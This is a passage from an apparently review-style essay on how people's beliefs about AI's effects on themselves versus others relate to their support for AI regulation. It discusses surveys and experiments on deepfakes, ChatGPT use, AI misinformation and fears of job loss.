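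The two beliefs unsurprisingly go together, since misinformation is mostly dangerous if people believe it. A correlation between them doesn't show that either is mistaken. Douglas and Sutton's participants didn't overestimate how much persuasion influenced others, and most people in Lyons's surveys who thought themselves harder to fool were right. The argument is also about alarm, and people can be alarmed about misinformation without wanting it banned.

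### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because researchers asked people about different restrictions. Censoring pornography, having a platform review posts and passing a law against fake news have different drawbacks and different opponents. Early studies often asked whether people would write to a politician to call for restrictions. In *Another Point of View*, Julie Andsager suspects that many of the positive results were artefacts of people giving answers that sounded good or that earlier questions had suggested.

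Results for corrective action are just as mixed. Li and Yan (2024), in *Does a perceptual gap lead to actions against digital misinformation?*, surveyed 1,500 Chinese medical students in April 2022. Medical students have better reason than most people to think that health misinformation fools others more than themselves, but those who saw a larger gap were less willing to rebut false health claims online or to spread correct information. Li and Yan had predicted that they would be more willing to rebut false claims, as some earlier studies had found. Students who were confident that they could identify and check misinformation were more willing to act, though they also tended to see a larger gap.

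Differences between countries are harder to establish. The Koreans' average support for regulating COVID-19 misinformation was about 80% of the way up the scale, while the Americans' average support for regulating platforms was less than halfway up theirs. Koreans may be more comfortable with regulation, but the gap may also reflect the topic and timing, since the Koreans were answering questions about false health claims during an epidemic and the Americans about social media companies in an ordinary spring. Chung and Wihbey's surveys allow a much better comparison because they covered all four countries in the same few months, and they found differences in attitudes to regulation.

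Support for a restriction should also depend on whether people trust whoever would enforce it. Cheng and Chen suggested in 2020 that wariness of government might explain why some studies find no link between the gap and support for government regulation. This is plausible but poorly tested. Riedl and colleagues found that people who trusted platforms more were also more supportive of government regulation of them, which is odd if people see government as the alternative to platforms they distrust. Trusting people may trust both, but the survey didn't measure trust in government, so there is no way to check.

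Distrust of the government could easily outweigh concern for others. A Kenyan shopkeeper may be certain that fake news fools half her customers and still not want a government that is running for re-election to decide which news is fake.

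## What studies of AI found about support for AI regulation

The results of early surveys about AI most resemble those for gambling advertisements. People who think AI strongly affects others are sometimes more supportive of regulation, while the effect they expect on themselves makes little difference to their support. But most of these surveys were about whether AI-generated content sways opinions, or how well people use chatbots. Researchers have hardly ever asked people how much AI will harm them, how much it will harm others and whether they want it regulated, and then analyzed the two harm ratings separately.

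### Deepfakes in Switzerland

The most informative test is by Vogler and colleagues, who surveyed 1,361 people aged 16 and over in French- and German-speaking Switzerland in September 2023. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to search the data for a significant result. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated how much they agreed that deepfakes influence their own opinion (3.53 on average) and the opinion of the Swiss population in general (4.70).

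The standardised gap was 0.77. The slightly different formula used for AIMS would give 0.74, about two and a half times the AIMS gap for people in the USA. Some respondents must have been guessing, since 43% hadn't heard of deepfakes before the study.

A large average gap doesn't mean that the gap affects support for regulation. The gap can help explain why some Swiss people want a ban and others don't only if it varies from person to person. It did vary, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so Vogler and colleagues had ample variation to test for an effect.

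The researchers put both ratings into one equation, along with trust in institutions, age, education and several perceived risks. The table shows how much support for regulating deepfakes changed with each extra point on one rating when the other factors in the equation stayed the same.

| Belief, rated from 1 to 7 | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes influence the opinion of the Swiss population | 0.07 |
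| Deepfakes influence my own opinion | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Deepfakes are a risk to the media | 0.33 |
| Deepfakes are a risk to the economy | 0.26 |
| Deepfakes are a risk to me | 0.07 |
| Deepfakes are a risk to politics | 0.00 (not significant) |

The effect in the first row is statistically significant but small. Someone who gave the highest rating for influence on the Swiss population would be about 0.4 points more supportive of regulation than someone who gave the lowest. The same comparison for risk to the media gives a difference of two points. Vogler and colleagues also tested for a second-person effect by adding the product of the two influence ratings to the model. Its coefficient was slightly positive (0.02) but not significant (p = .074).

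These results barely fit the influence of presumed influence. As in the Korean COVID-19 survey, there was a distinction between feeling influenced and feeling threatened. The items on risk to oneself covered privacy and the fear that someone would make a deepfake of the respondent. People who felt threatened in this way supported regulation slightly more, while people who thought deepfakes influenced their opinions supported it, if anything, slightly less.

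The result for perceived political risk is surprising, because people often cite rigged elections as a reason to regulate deepfakes. Vogler and colleagues suggest that people may see the danger but doubt that the state can deal with it. A simpler possible explanation is that most people who think deepfakes can swing an election also think they can damage the media, so perceived political risk adds little to the prediction of support for regulation once the model includes perceived risk to the media.

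### What adjusting for risk may hide

The estimate of 0.07 for influence on others may be too low because the equation also holds the perceived risks constant. Suppose someone thinks deepfakes sway Swiss opinion, concludes that they endanger the media, and therefore wants them regulated. Their belief about other people led them to support regulation, but comparing them only with people who see the same risk to the media removes most of that belief's effect.

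Vogler and colleagues' appendix can be used to estimate how much is missing. It reports how strongly presumed influence on others predicted each perceived risk. Multiplying that figure by the risk's effect on support gives the indirect effect of presumed influence on support through that risk.

| Route from influence on others to support | Influence to risk | Risk to support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
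| Through risk to the media | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Through risk to the economy | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Through risk to oneself | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Through risk to politics | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Directly | | | 0.07 |
| Total | | | 0.28 |

The total is four times the published coefficient and close to what Youn and colleagues found for casino advertisements. It is approximate because the equations in the appendix adjust for slightly different variables.

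The figure of 0.28 is also an upper estimate, because it assumes that beliefs about influence produce beliefs about risk. A person who simply dislikes deepfakes may agree with every negative survey statement about them, and if so, the estimate should be adjusted for beliefs about risk. The true figure is probably between 0.07 and 0.28.

The same calculation for influence on oneself gives −0.03, almost the same as the published −0.04. So adjusting for risk may hide an effect of people's beliefs about others, but it doesn't seem to hide an effect of feeling safer than others.

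Concern about the media may also have little to do with other people's gullibility. Respondents agreed most strongly with the statement that deepfakes can undermine trust in Swiss media (6.15 out of 7). Fakes could do this even if nobody fell for them, because viewers who know that fakes are common may stop believing real videos. The baker could think his neighbours too suspicious rather than too trusting and still want deepfakes regulated out of sociotropic concern.

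### The result for Swiss women

Only 36% of the respondents were men, so Vogler and colleagues weighted the answers to match the Swiss population. On average, each man under 25 counted as more than two respondents, and each woman aged 25 to 34 as less than half of one. The product of the two ratings, used to test the second-person effect, was significant without the weights (p = .040) but not with them.

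They therefore ran an unplanned comparison of men and women. The product had a coefficient of 0.05 among women and about zero among men, and the difference was just significant (p = .043). They describe this as a potential second-person effect among women and suggest that it may reflect deepfake pornography, which mostly targets women.

However, the predicted levels of support don't look much like a second-person effect. The table shows these levels for women, relative to a woman with average ratings. "Weak" and "strong" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

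| | Weak influence on self | Strong influence on self |
|---|---|---|
| Weak influence on others | +0.12 | −0.33 |
| Strong influence on others | +0.08 | +0.12 |

Women who thought that deepfakes strongly influenced both themselves and others were no more supportive of regulation than women who thought deepfakes had little influence on either. Vogler and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern isn't clear-cut. Women who thought deepfakes influenced them but not others were the least supportive. People with this unusual view were also the least supportive in the Korean survey.

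Pornography isn't a convincing explanation, because the question was about influence on opinions. A woman can fear that an ex-boyfriend will put her face in a pornographic video without thinking that deepfakes change her mind. The survey did measure that fear, in the items on risk to oneself, and women scored higher on them than men (4.22 against 3.88). But the difference between men and women appeared in an analysis that held that rating constant. A new study could ask women directly about being the target of a deepfake, and test whether that fear predicts their support for regulation more strongly than men's fear predicts theirs.

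### Skill with ChatGPT

Chung and colleagues asked Americans how well they and other people could use ChatGPT critically, ethically and efficiently. Those who saw a bigger gap between their own skill and other people's were less supportive of regulating ChatGPT and more supportive of literacy programmes. People who thought they benefited more from ChatGPT than others did also favoured literacy programmes.

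The result for regulation seems to support the second prediction, that people who feel safe see little need for rules, but it may have another explanation. A letting agent who writes all his contracts with ChatGPT, for example, may oppose regulation because he is afraid of losing a useful tool, whatever he thinks of other users.

The Swiss survey gives some support to the idea that people who oppose regulation are protecting a tool they like. Vogler and colleagues predicted that people who were confident they could spot deepfakes would want less regulation, but found that they wanted slightly more (0.05 for each extra point of confidence, p = .027). Hardly any respondents had a stake in the technology, as only 36 of the 1,361 had ever made a deepfake. Unlike being good at using ChatGPT, being good at spotting deepfakes gives people no reason to oppose restrictions on the technology.

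Chung and colleagues found that how much better people thought they were than others at using ChatGPT depended on how much they thought they knew about it, not on how much they actually knew. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a survey of seven countries that measured knowledge with three factual questions, including one that asked people to identify Anthropic as an AI company. People who answered all three correctly were more supportive of regulating AI. So people who know more about AI seem to want more regulation, even though those who think they use it better than others want less.

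Not every study has found a link between the gap and support for regulation. In 2025, Zeng and colleagues reported that among 974 people in Taiwan, the gap did not predict attitudes to AI regulation in any generation. Because this result is for the gap alone, it could mean that expected effects on oneself and on others raise support equally, or that neither affects it.

### AI-generated misinformation

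People may be more willing to admit that they are influenced by AI-generated misinformation than by most media. In *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, Fu and Li (2026) analysed 726 questionnaires and found that respondents recognised that they, too, were easily influenced by it. Interviewees in *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance* had said much the same.

Fu and Li's respondents were more willing to take corrective action the more influence they saw on themselves or on others. Neither rating was significantly related to restrictive action. People who believe AI fakes can fool anyone may think everybody has to check claims, and may doubt that a rule could keep the fakes out. But Fu and Li's result doesn't contradict Vogler and colleagues', because a survey of this size would miss a link as weak as the Swiss one about half the time.

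Li and Yan found that medical students were less willing to rebut false claims when they saw a bigger gap between the influence on others and the influence on themselves. The result for corrective action is compatible with this finding if willingness rises more with the influence people see on themselves than with the influence they see on others.

*The (Un)desirable shield* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a larger American study, found a link with support for restrictions, but it instead asked how much people thought warning labels affected them and the general public. The labels were attached to AI-generated disinformation attacking Democratic and Republican candidates in the 2024 presidential election. The study surveyed 2,373 people online.

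People who thought the labels had a stronger effect on others were more supportive of restrictive policies. Those who thought the labels had a stronger effect on themselves were more likely to take individual steps, such as improving their AI literacy, but were no more supportive of regulation. The theory of the influence of presumed influence predicts this pattern.

However, a warning label is a remedy. People who think labels make other voters more careful have a good opinion of labels, and probably of similar rules, so we would expect them to be more supportive of restrictions even if they don't think other voters are especially gullible. Wei and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence of faith in regulation than of fear of AI.

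Politics also affected the answers. The results varied with how desirable people thought the labels were, particularly when the disinformation attacked Republicans. If people's view of a label depends on whose candidate it protects, their estimate of its effect on others may partly reflect which side they are on.

### One score for four kinds of harm

The strongest link between expected harm and support for AI regulation comes from the 2023 AIMS supplement. Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk by averaging four ratings: the three AIMS ratings of harm (to oneself, to people in the USA and to future generations) and agreement that AI is likely to cause human extinction.

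They used this score to predict support for slowing AI down, through public campaigns or government regulation, and for banning smarter-than-human AI, data centres big enough to train it, and sentient AI. After adjusting for trust and characteristics such as age, sex and politics, they found that support rose with each standard deviation of perceived risk, by 0.49 standard deviations for slowing AI down and 0.59 for bans. Adding the score raised the share of variation in support that the model explained from 28% to 46% for slowing down, and from 20% to 46% for bans.

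These links are far stronger than those in any of the surveys about influence. But they don't show whether harm to oneself or harm to others matters, because people with very different views can get the same score.

| Imagined respondent | Harm to self | Harm to Americans | Harm to future generations | Extinction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel receptionist | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Truck driver | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
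| Copywriter | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The receptionist thinks AI is much less dangerous to her than to other people, the truck driver thinks it is equally dangerous to him and to others, and the copywriter thinks it is more dangerous to her. Bullock and colleagues' model predicts that all three will support regulation equally if they are alike in other ways.

The score behaves much like the total in the diamond model, so its large positive coefficient can't show whether perceived harm to oneself slightly raises support, slightly lowers it or has no effect.

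The figures may also be slightly too high, because some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Average agreement was 4.90 with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and 3.40 with its opposite. On a seven-point scale, consistent answers to opposite statements should add up to 8, but these add up to 8.30, so respondents leaned slightly towards agreeing. Agreeing with any of the statements about risk and bans indicated worry or support, while agreeing with one of the three about slowing down indicated opposition. This may partly explain why perceived risk predicted support for bans better than support for slowing down.

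### What a reanalysis could show

The AIMS data are publicly available on Mendeley Data, so a researcher could find out without a new survey whose expected harm predicts support for slowing AI down. They would replace the single score with the four separate ratings and keep the rest of the model the same. The coefficient for harm to oneself would then show whether, among people who expect the same harm to Americans, those who feel safer themselves are more or less supportive of slowing AI down.

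A clearly negative coefficient on the rating for self would be the first good evidence of a strict third-person effect for harm from AI. A positive one would mean that, among people equally worried about others, those who felt safe themselves were somewhat less supportive of regulation. Adding the product of the ratings for self and Americans would test for a second-person effect.

The sample is large enough to make the reanalysis worthwhile. The four ratings are closely related, with an average correlation of about .65, which makes their effects harder to separate. Even so, with 1,099 respondents, the reanalysis would have about an 80% chance of detecting a coefficient of 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. It could easily miss a weaker effect, but such an effect would matter very little compared with a coefficient of 0.49 for overall risk.

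The reanalysis could also compare expected harm to future generations with expected harm to living Americans. If support for regulation depended more on harm to future generations, people's views of how gullible or exposed their neighbours are would matter less than media researchers have assumed. The extinction rating is harder to classify as harm to others, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone expects to be killed too.

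The separate ratings would still overlap, because "people in the USA" includes the respondent. People who see a danger to Americans but none to themselves are rare, perhaps 130 of the 1,099 if they were as common as in the main AIMS survey, so the result would depend mostly on people whose two ratings differ only slightly. Gloomy respondents could also make each kind of harm look more influential than it is. Using the reversed statement about regulation as the outcome would at least show whether people who agree with every statement are distorting the result.

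### Influence, skill and harm compared

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they compared support for regulation with quite different beliefs:

| Study | Belief | Link with support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Vogler and colleagues | Deepfakes influence other people's opinions | Weak, positive |
| Vogler and colleagues | Deepfakes influence my own opinion | Not significant |
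| Vogler and colleagues | Deepfakes threaten my privacy or image | Weak, positive |
| Wei and colleagues | Warning labels affect others | Positive |
| Wei and colleagues | Warning labels affect me | None |
| Fu and Li | AI-generated misinformation influences me, or others | Not significant |
| Chung and colleagues | I use ChatGPT better than others | Negative |
| Zeng and colleagues | Gap between self and others | None |
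| Bullock and colleagues | AI harms me, Americans and future generations, or causes extinction | Strong, positive |

None of the ratings of influence on oneself predicted support for regulation. Only one clear measure of harm to oneself had its own coefficient, and it predicted support weakly. Most of the studies in the table were about content that people might believe, so a survey about layoffs or medical errors could easily produce a different result.

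Trust in government seems to matter less for AI than the example of the Kenyan shopkeeper suggests. In the Swiss survey, each extra point of trust in politics and the media was associated with 0.09 more points of support. Bullock and colleagues reported coefficients of 0.16 for slowing AI down and 0.12 for bans, but two of the three questions in their trust score were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Using only the question about trust itself lowered both coefficients to 0.08. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in government and support for regulation. Doubts about whether the government could control AI may therefore reduce support more than a general dislike of politicians does.

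### Whether support is already too high

If nearly everyone already wants AI regulated, there may be little disagreement for the gap to explain. The best recent figures on support for regulation come from Lundgren and Tallberg, who in December 2025 asked 14,239 people in seven countries how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Country | Average support | Standard deviation |
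|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | 1.00 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 1.47 |
| United States | 5.40 | 1.59 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 1.44 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 1.66 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 1.89 |
| India | 4.77 | 1.97 |
| All seven | 5.28 | 1.63 |

Average support was high in every study, but respondents still disagreed a lot. The Swiss (5.10) and AIMS (4.79 and 4.71) averages were lower, with similar standard deviations. Perceived risk and the other predictors accounted for 46% of the variation in the AIMS survey, and Vogler and colleagues' predictors accounted for about a third in theirs. If high support had left no variation to predict, those predictors would have failed too, so high support is not a good explanation for the weak results for influence on others.

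The answer scale could still hide differences among the most worried people. The nurse and the translator both rate harm to others at 6. The translator may want regulation much more, but if both strongly agree that AI requires regulation, both will answer 7. This would make a second-person effect particularly hard to find, because it is a difference among the strongest supporters.

Researchers could look for it where opinions differ more, as in India, but some of that variation is just careless answering. Only 47% of Indian respondents passed a check on whether they had read a question properly, compared with 69% in China. (The check was demanding, and Lundgren and Tallberg found much the same preferences when they kept only the people who passed.)

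People can agree that AI requires regulation without accepting any trade-off or committing to a particular rule, so a better approach is to ask what they would give up. Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

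People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong. In 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the choice couldn't reveal a preference for safety or innovation. In the other pairs, people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time. That is a clear majority, but people disagreed far more on this than on whether AI requires regulation at all.

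Lundgren and Tallberg also asked respondents whether AI was an opportunity or a risk for society, and whether they expected it to affect them personally for better or worse. People who saw a risk to society preferred safety more strongly than those who saw an opportunity. So did people who expected AI to affect them badly, whether at work, through policing or in war. This is hard to reconcile with a strict third-person effect, in which feeling safe makes people keener on protection. But Lundgren and Tallberg analysed the two questions separately, and people who expect AI to make their own lives worse probably also expect it to be bad for society. Their preference for safety could come entirely from their belief about society.

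## Fear for one's own job, fear for everyone's, and support for AI rules

Fears about job loss show more clearly than fears about deepfakes whether people want AI regulated for their own sake or for everyone's. Anyone can come across a fake video, but AI threatens some occupations much more than others, so researchers can compare people whose own work is at risk with people who expect only others to suffer. For example, a payroll clerk who has watched software take over half her tasks and a roofer who has only read about this may agree about what AI will do to the country's jobs. If the clerk wants stricter rules than the roofer, her worry about her own job is probably the reason.

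But the clerk might prefer a retraining course, or generous unemployment benefits while she looks for other work, over rules on AI. Researchers who study jobs usually ask about several such policies, and people's answers differ too much to count them all as support for regulation.

### Voting on the national economy

Political scientists have argued about personal and national concerns for nearly fifty years. In studies published in 1979 and 1981, Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet found that Americans' views of the national economy predicted their votes much better than personal hardship did, a pattern they called sociotropic voting. David Sears and Carolyn Funk later reviewed research on policy views and concluded that self-interest usually has little effect on them. Unemployed people, for example, were not much more likely than others to support government-guaranteed jobs. Self-interest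 mattered more when the stakes were large and obvious, as when Californian homeowners voted on cutting their own property tax.

If AI is like most of these cases, people's views on regulation should depend mainly on what they expect to happen to workers in general. But the research has some well-known problems.

In 1983, Gerald Kramer pointed out that everyone in a survey lives in the same national economy. The economy itself therefore can't explain why people in the same survey rate it differently. Politics often explains the difference, because people tend to rate the economy more highly when their own party is in power. Politics may also affect what people expect AI to do to jobs, and even how they see their own prospects. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 50% of employed Democrats were worried about losing their job or hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans,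 though differences in the jobs they do may explain some of that gap.

Another problem is that few workers expect AI to harm them personally. Bracha and Tang (2025), in *Shaping the Future of Work*, report a survey that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston added to a monthly panel of about 1,300 American household heads in December 2024. Only 5% of workers expected to lose their job because of AI. About 11% expected some bad outcome at work, which included losing income or having to find another job without being able to adapt to AI on their own.

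A fear this rare can't explain much of the variation in public opinion, however strongly it affects the people who have it. Suppose that people who fear for their own job are half a standard deviation more supportive of regulation than everyone else. If 5% of people have this fear, it accounts for about 1% of the variation in support. Now suppose that seeing a threat to jobs in general makes the same difference, and that 42% of people see one, as in the Economic Innovation Group's poll. That belief accounts for about 6%. It would look five times as important in a survey, although the fear and the belief each raise a person's support by the same amount.

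Bracha and Tang didn't ask about regulation, so their survey shows only how many people had a personal reason to want it. More respondents expected AI to hurt their finances than feared losing their job, with 21% expecting to be worse off within one to five years. That share has probably grown since 2024. In 2026, 41% of workers told Annenberg they were worried, but that figure can include milder concerns, because a person can be somewhat worried about losing a few hours without expecting to lose the job.

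Sociotropic concern can also be selfish, as Kinder and Kiewiet stressed. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) cites research in which rich people in very unequal regions were more supportive of redistribution because they feared crime.

### Reading about one's own kind of work

An experiment can get around Kramer's objection. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) gave people information about how technology will affect either routine, repetitive work or white-collar, cognitive work. A placebo group received neither. Some participants therefore learned about a threat to their own type of job, while others learned about a threat to someone else's.

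The invented numbers in the table show how this design separates the two motives. Each number is the rise in support for regulation, on a seven-point scale, compared with the placebo group.

| Reader | Threat to routine work | Threat to white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Routine workers | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| White-collar workers | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Reading about the other type of job raises support by 0.15 on average, and fear for one's own type of work can't explain that increase. Reading about one's own type raises support by 0.35, so self-interest adds 0.2. Including both types of reader is important because the news about white-collar work is more alarming to everyone in this example, and a researcher who studied only white-collar workers would mistake some of that alarm for self-interest.

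Heinrich and Witko expected both motives to matter, so that any news of a threat would raise support for regulation and news about one's own type of job would raise it further. On average, people responded only modestly, but those who knew more about technology responded strongly to the information about AI, in the way Heinrich and Witko had predicted.

Knowledge of AI may help people see that news about it applies to them. An insurance underwriter who reads that AI can perform "cognitive tasks" has to know something about AI to see that these include assessing insurance applications. But the experiment didn't assign knowledge at random, and people who know a lot about technology may read such information more carefully. News about one's own type of job also isn't purely about oneself, since the underwriter may be two years from retirement and worried about the trainees. The payroll clerk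 presents a different difficulty, because her work is both white-collar and repetitive.

According to Haslberger and colleagues, Baobao Zhang, in a series of studies published in 2022, told people about the risk of automation either in general or in their own job. The information changed their beliefs about the risk, but neither kind changed the policies they wanted.

Anelli and colleagues instead showed workers videos of large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, performing the most frequent core task in the viewer's occupation. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that the videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Watching a program do your work may be more convincing than reading a percentage. The study is some of the best evidence that a threat to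 one's own job can change views on regulation, although the videos may also have made viewers worry about other people's jobs.

*The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, an experiment presented at a conference in April 2026, corrects people's beliefs about the risk to their own job and then measures their economic anxiety and support for various policies. The conference summary gives no results. The design is promising because the corrections can either raise or lower people's estimates of their risk. If personal fear drives support, people who learn that their job is safer than they thought should become less supportive.

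### Forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2060

Another way to make a threat feel personal is to bring it closer in time. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three forecasts. In all three, experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, but the date was 2026, 2030 or 2060. Participants then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated, and rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

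UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three forecasts hardly changed people's estimates of when jobs would disappear. Taken together, the forecasts made people more concerned about technological unemployment, though only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly on its own. They did not change support for limiting automation, funding retraining or introducing a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work).

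Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable than 2026 or 2030. If so, much of the extra worry can't have been about participants' own jobs, since someone aged 45 in 2024 would be 81 by then. But there may be nothing special about 2060. If every forecast raised worry by a tenth of a standard deviation and the four groups were about the same size, each forecast would have had roughly a 40% chance of producing a significant result, so we should expect about one significant result out of three.

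The lack of any effect on policy views also doesn't show that worry about jobs has no effect on support for regulation, because the forecasts barely made people more worried. If worry rose by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of worry raised support for limits on automation by 0.3, support would rise by only 0.03. An experiment of this size would detect that change about one time in ten. The result does show that telling people a date is a poor way to win their support for regulation.

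Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. A person who expected AI to take over most work by 2027 should find a forecast of 2060 reassuring, while someone who had never thought about it may be alarmed. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found something like this when they gave Americans and Germans scientific information about automation and jobs. Before reading it, a majority saw automation as a major threat to overall employment, and about a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. The information reduced these concerns, but it moved people's policy preferences in opposite directions depending on their earlier beliefs.

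### Slowing technology down or helping the people it displaces

*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people who fear losing their job want insurance against it, such as higher unemployment benefits, as economists often assume. In a survey of Spanish workers carried out before the release of ChatGPT, the most worried workers were 28 percentage points more supportive than the least worried of slowing the adoption of new technology at work. They were no more supportive of higher unemployment benefits or of better social services paid for by higher taxes.

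An experiment in the same survey suggests that worry was at least partly the cause. Gallego and colleagues asked a random group of people three neutral questions about technology at work before asking about policy. Answering them raised support for slowing technology down among people whose other answers suggested they were pessimistic about their job prospects, and made no difference among optimists. It didn't raise demand for redistribution in either group.

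Two-thirds of the survey's control group wanted companies to adopt technology faster, and less than 5% wanted them to slow down. Many worried workers were therefore probably less enthusiastic about speeding up, rather than in favour of slowing down. The analysis also didn't include a separate rating of the threat to other people's jobs, so some of the 28 points may come from concern for workers in general.

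Bicchi, Kuo and Gallego later separated Spanish workers' fear of being replaced by technology from a more general apprehension about its impact in the workplace in *Unpacking Technological Risks*. Fear of replacement was associated with modestly higher support for some redistribution. General apprehension was associated with support for restricting technology, but not for redistribution. This makes sense if workers who expect to lose their jobs mostly want money to live on, while those who dislike what technology is doing to work want less technology. If so, support for restrictions depends less on fear of losing one's own job than the earlier survey suggested.

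Money may be a poor substitute for some jobs. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. It asked workers how large a guaranteed income would persuade them to leave their job. A fifth would have stayed even if offered 120% of their salary. Workers who feel this way gain little from a promise of benefits, and may prefer rules that protect their jobs.

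Most workers would have quit in exchange for an income equal to their salary, though, so attachment to work can't be the whole reason worried Spaniards didn't want more redistribution. They may have doubted that any government would pay them that much. Jacobs also found that people who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would accept less money to leave it, by two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation increase in perceived threat. Perhaps they reasoned that a job they expected to lose wasn't worth much, or perhaps pessimists both expect automation and settle for less.

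Beliefs about jobs in general go with support for a wider mixture of policies. In *Policy interventions for the future of work*, Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner (2025) surveyed 1,035 Australians and found that those who expected technology to replace jobs were more supportive of a basic income, taxes on technology companies, and education and training, but not of limits on working hours. Basic income and training don't restrict AI, so a person who is very worried about other people's jobs can favor policies that address that worry without supporting any regulation of the technology.

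Using AI can make people more supportive of helping workers and less supportive of restricting AI. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues asked 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge which of two arguments was more persuasive and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Using it did not make people more afraid of losing their job. It made them 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it, but more supportive of government-provided training.

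Haslberger and colleagues read this as sociotropic concern, meaning that people who expect to gain from AI want to help those who will lose. They proposed this explanation after registering different predictions, and they didn't ask participants what they expected to happen to other people's jobs. Self-interest could also explain the result. The question was about training for "everyone who wants to upgrade their skills", and people who have just discovered that ChatGPT can fix an email may want training for themselves. Bracha and Tang found a lot of interest in training among Americans too, with 49% of workers confident that they could adapt to AI if properly trained and fewer than 29% confident that they could do so on their own.

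PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a similar division, in which people who see AI as a threat prefer policies that delay or prevent job losses, and more optimistic people prefer programmes that help workers adapt. A study that combined support for retraining and restrictions into one score for "support for government action" could therefore find no effect of personal fear, even if fear raised support for one and lowered it for the other.

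### Warnings about the whole economy

Battiston and colleagues tested how people respond when politicians talk about jobs in general. In late 2024, they assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read one of three statements about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, or no statement. The politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology in the optimistic version, predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers in the pessimistic one, and combined both messages in the balanced one. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

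Among people who read no statement, 64% said that politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. This looks like good evidence that fear for everyone's jobs increases demand for rules, since the pessimistic statement did not mention the reader's own occupation.

All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, which included stronger regulation of AI. The increases were similar in size, and the statements also raised support for redistribution and education. If fear for other workers increased support for regulation, the pessimistic statement should have raised it more than the optimistic one. It did raise support more for a tax on robots, the policy most directly aimed at the replacement of workers. But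 it also came with a politician's promise to protect workers, so some people may have responded to the promise rather than to the forecast.

A statement about the economy can also frighten people about their own jobs. Battiston and colleagues asked everyone at the end of the survey how likely they were to lose their job to automation or AI within five years, so their data could be used to check whether the pessimistic statement raised these estimates. If it didn't, fear for oneself would be unlikely to explain the extra demand for intervention.

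People who want politicians to act on AI often don't press them to do it. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign one of three online petitions about AI, but only about 3% of the sample did. Worry about jobs may even discourage people from taking part in politics. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* describes research by Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, published in 2026, which found that seeing AI as a replacement for workers reduces political engagement. The payroll clerk might strongly want AI regulated and still not write to her representative, because she thinks no one can control what happens.

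Arguments about the costs of regulating AI may affect support for regulation more than warnings about AI's risks do. For *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo surveyed people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between April and August 2024. They tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it and the alternatives to government regulation, in areas that included misinformation, discrimination and the replacement of workers. All three kinds of argument could change support, but in most areas the argument about costs reduced it the most. If people who feel their jobs are safe have little to gain from regulation, that argument should sway them more than people who fear for their jobs. A similar experiment could test this by comparing the two groups.

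## Whether people who feel safer than others take fewer precautions

A worker who thinks AI threatens other people's jobs but not her own may still want regulation for their sake. But she has less reason to retrain, because retraining mostly helps the person who does it. So if feeling safe makes people less willing to act, the effect should show up more clearly in the precautions they take than in the laws they support.

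Most of the good evidence comes from health, where researchers have for decades compared how much risk people see with what they do about it. Much of this evidence concerns how people rate their own risk, regardless of how they rate other people's.

### Perceived risk and vaccination

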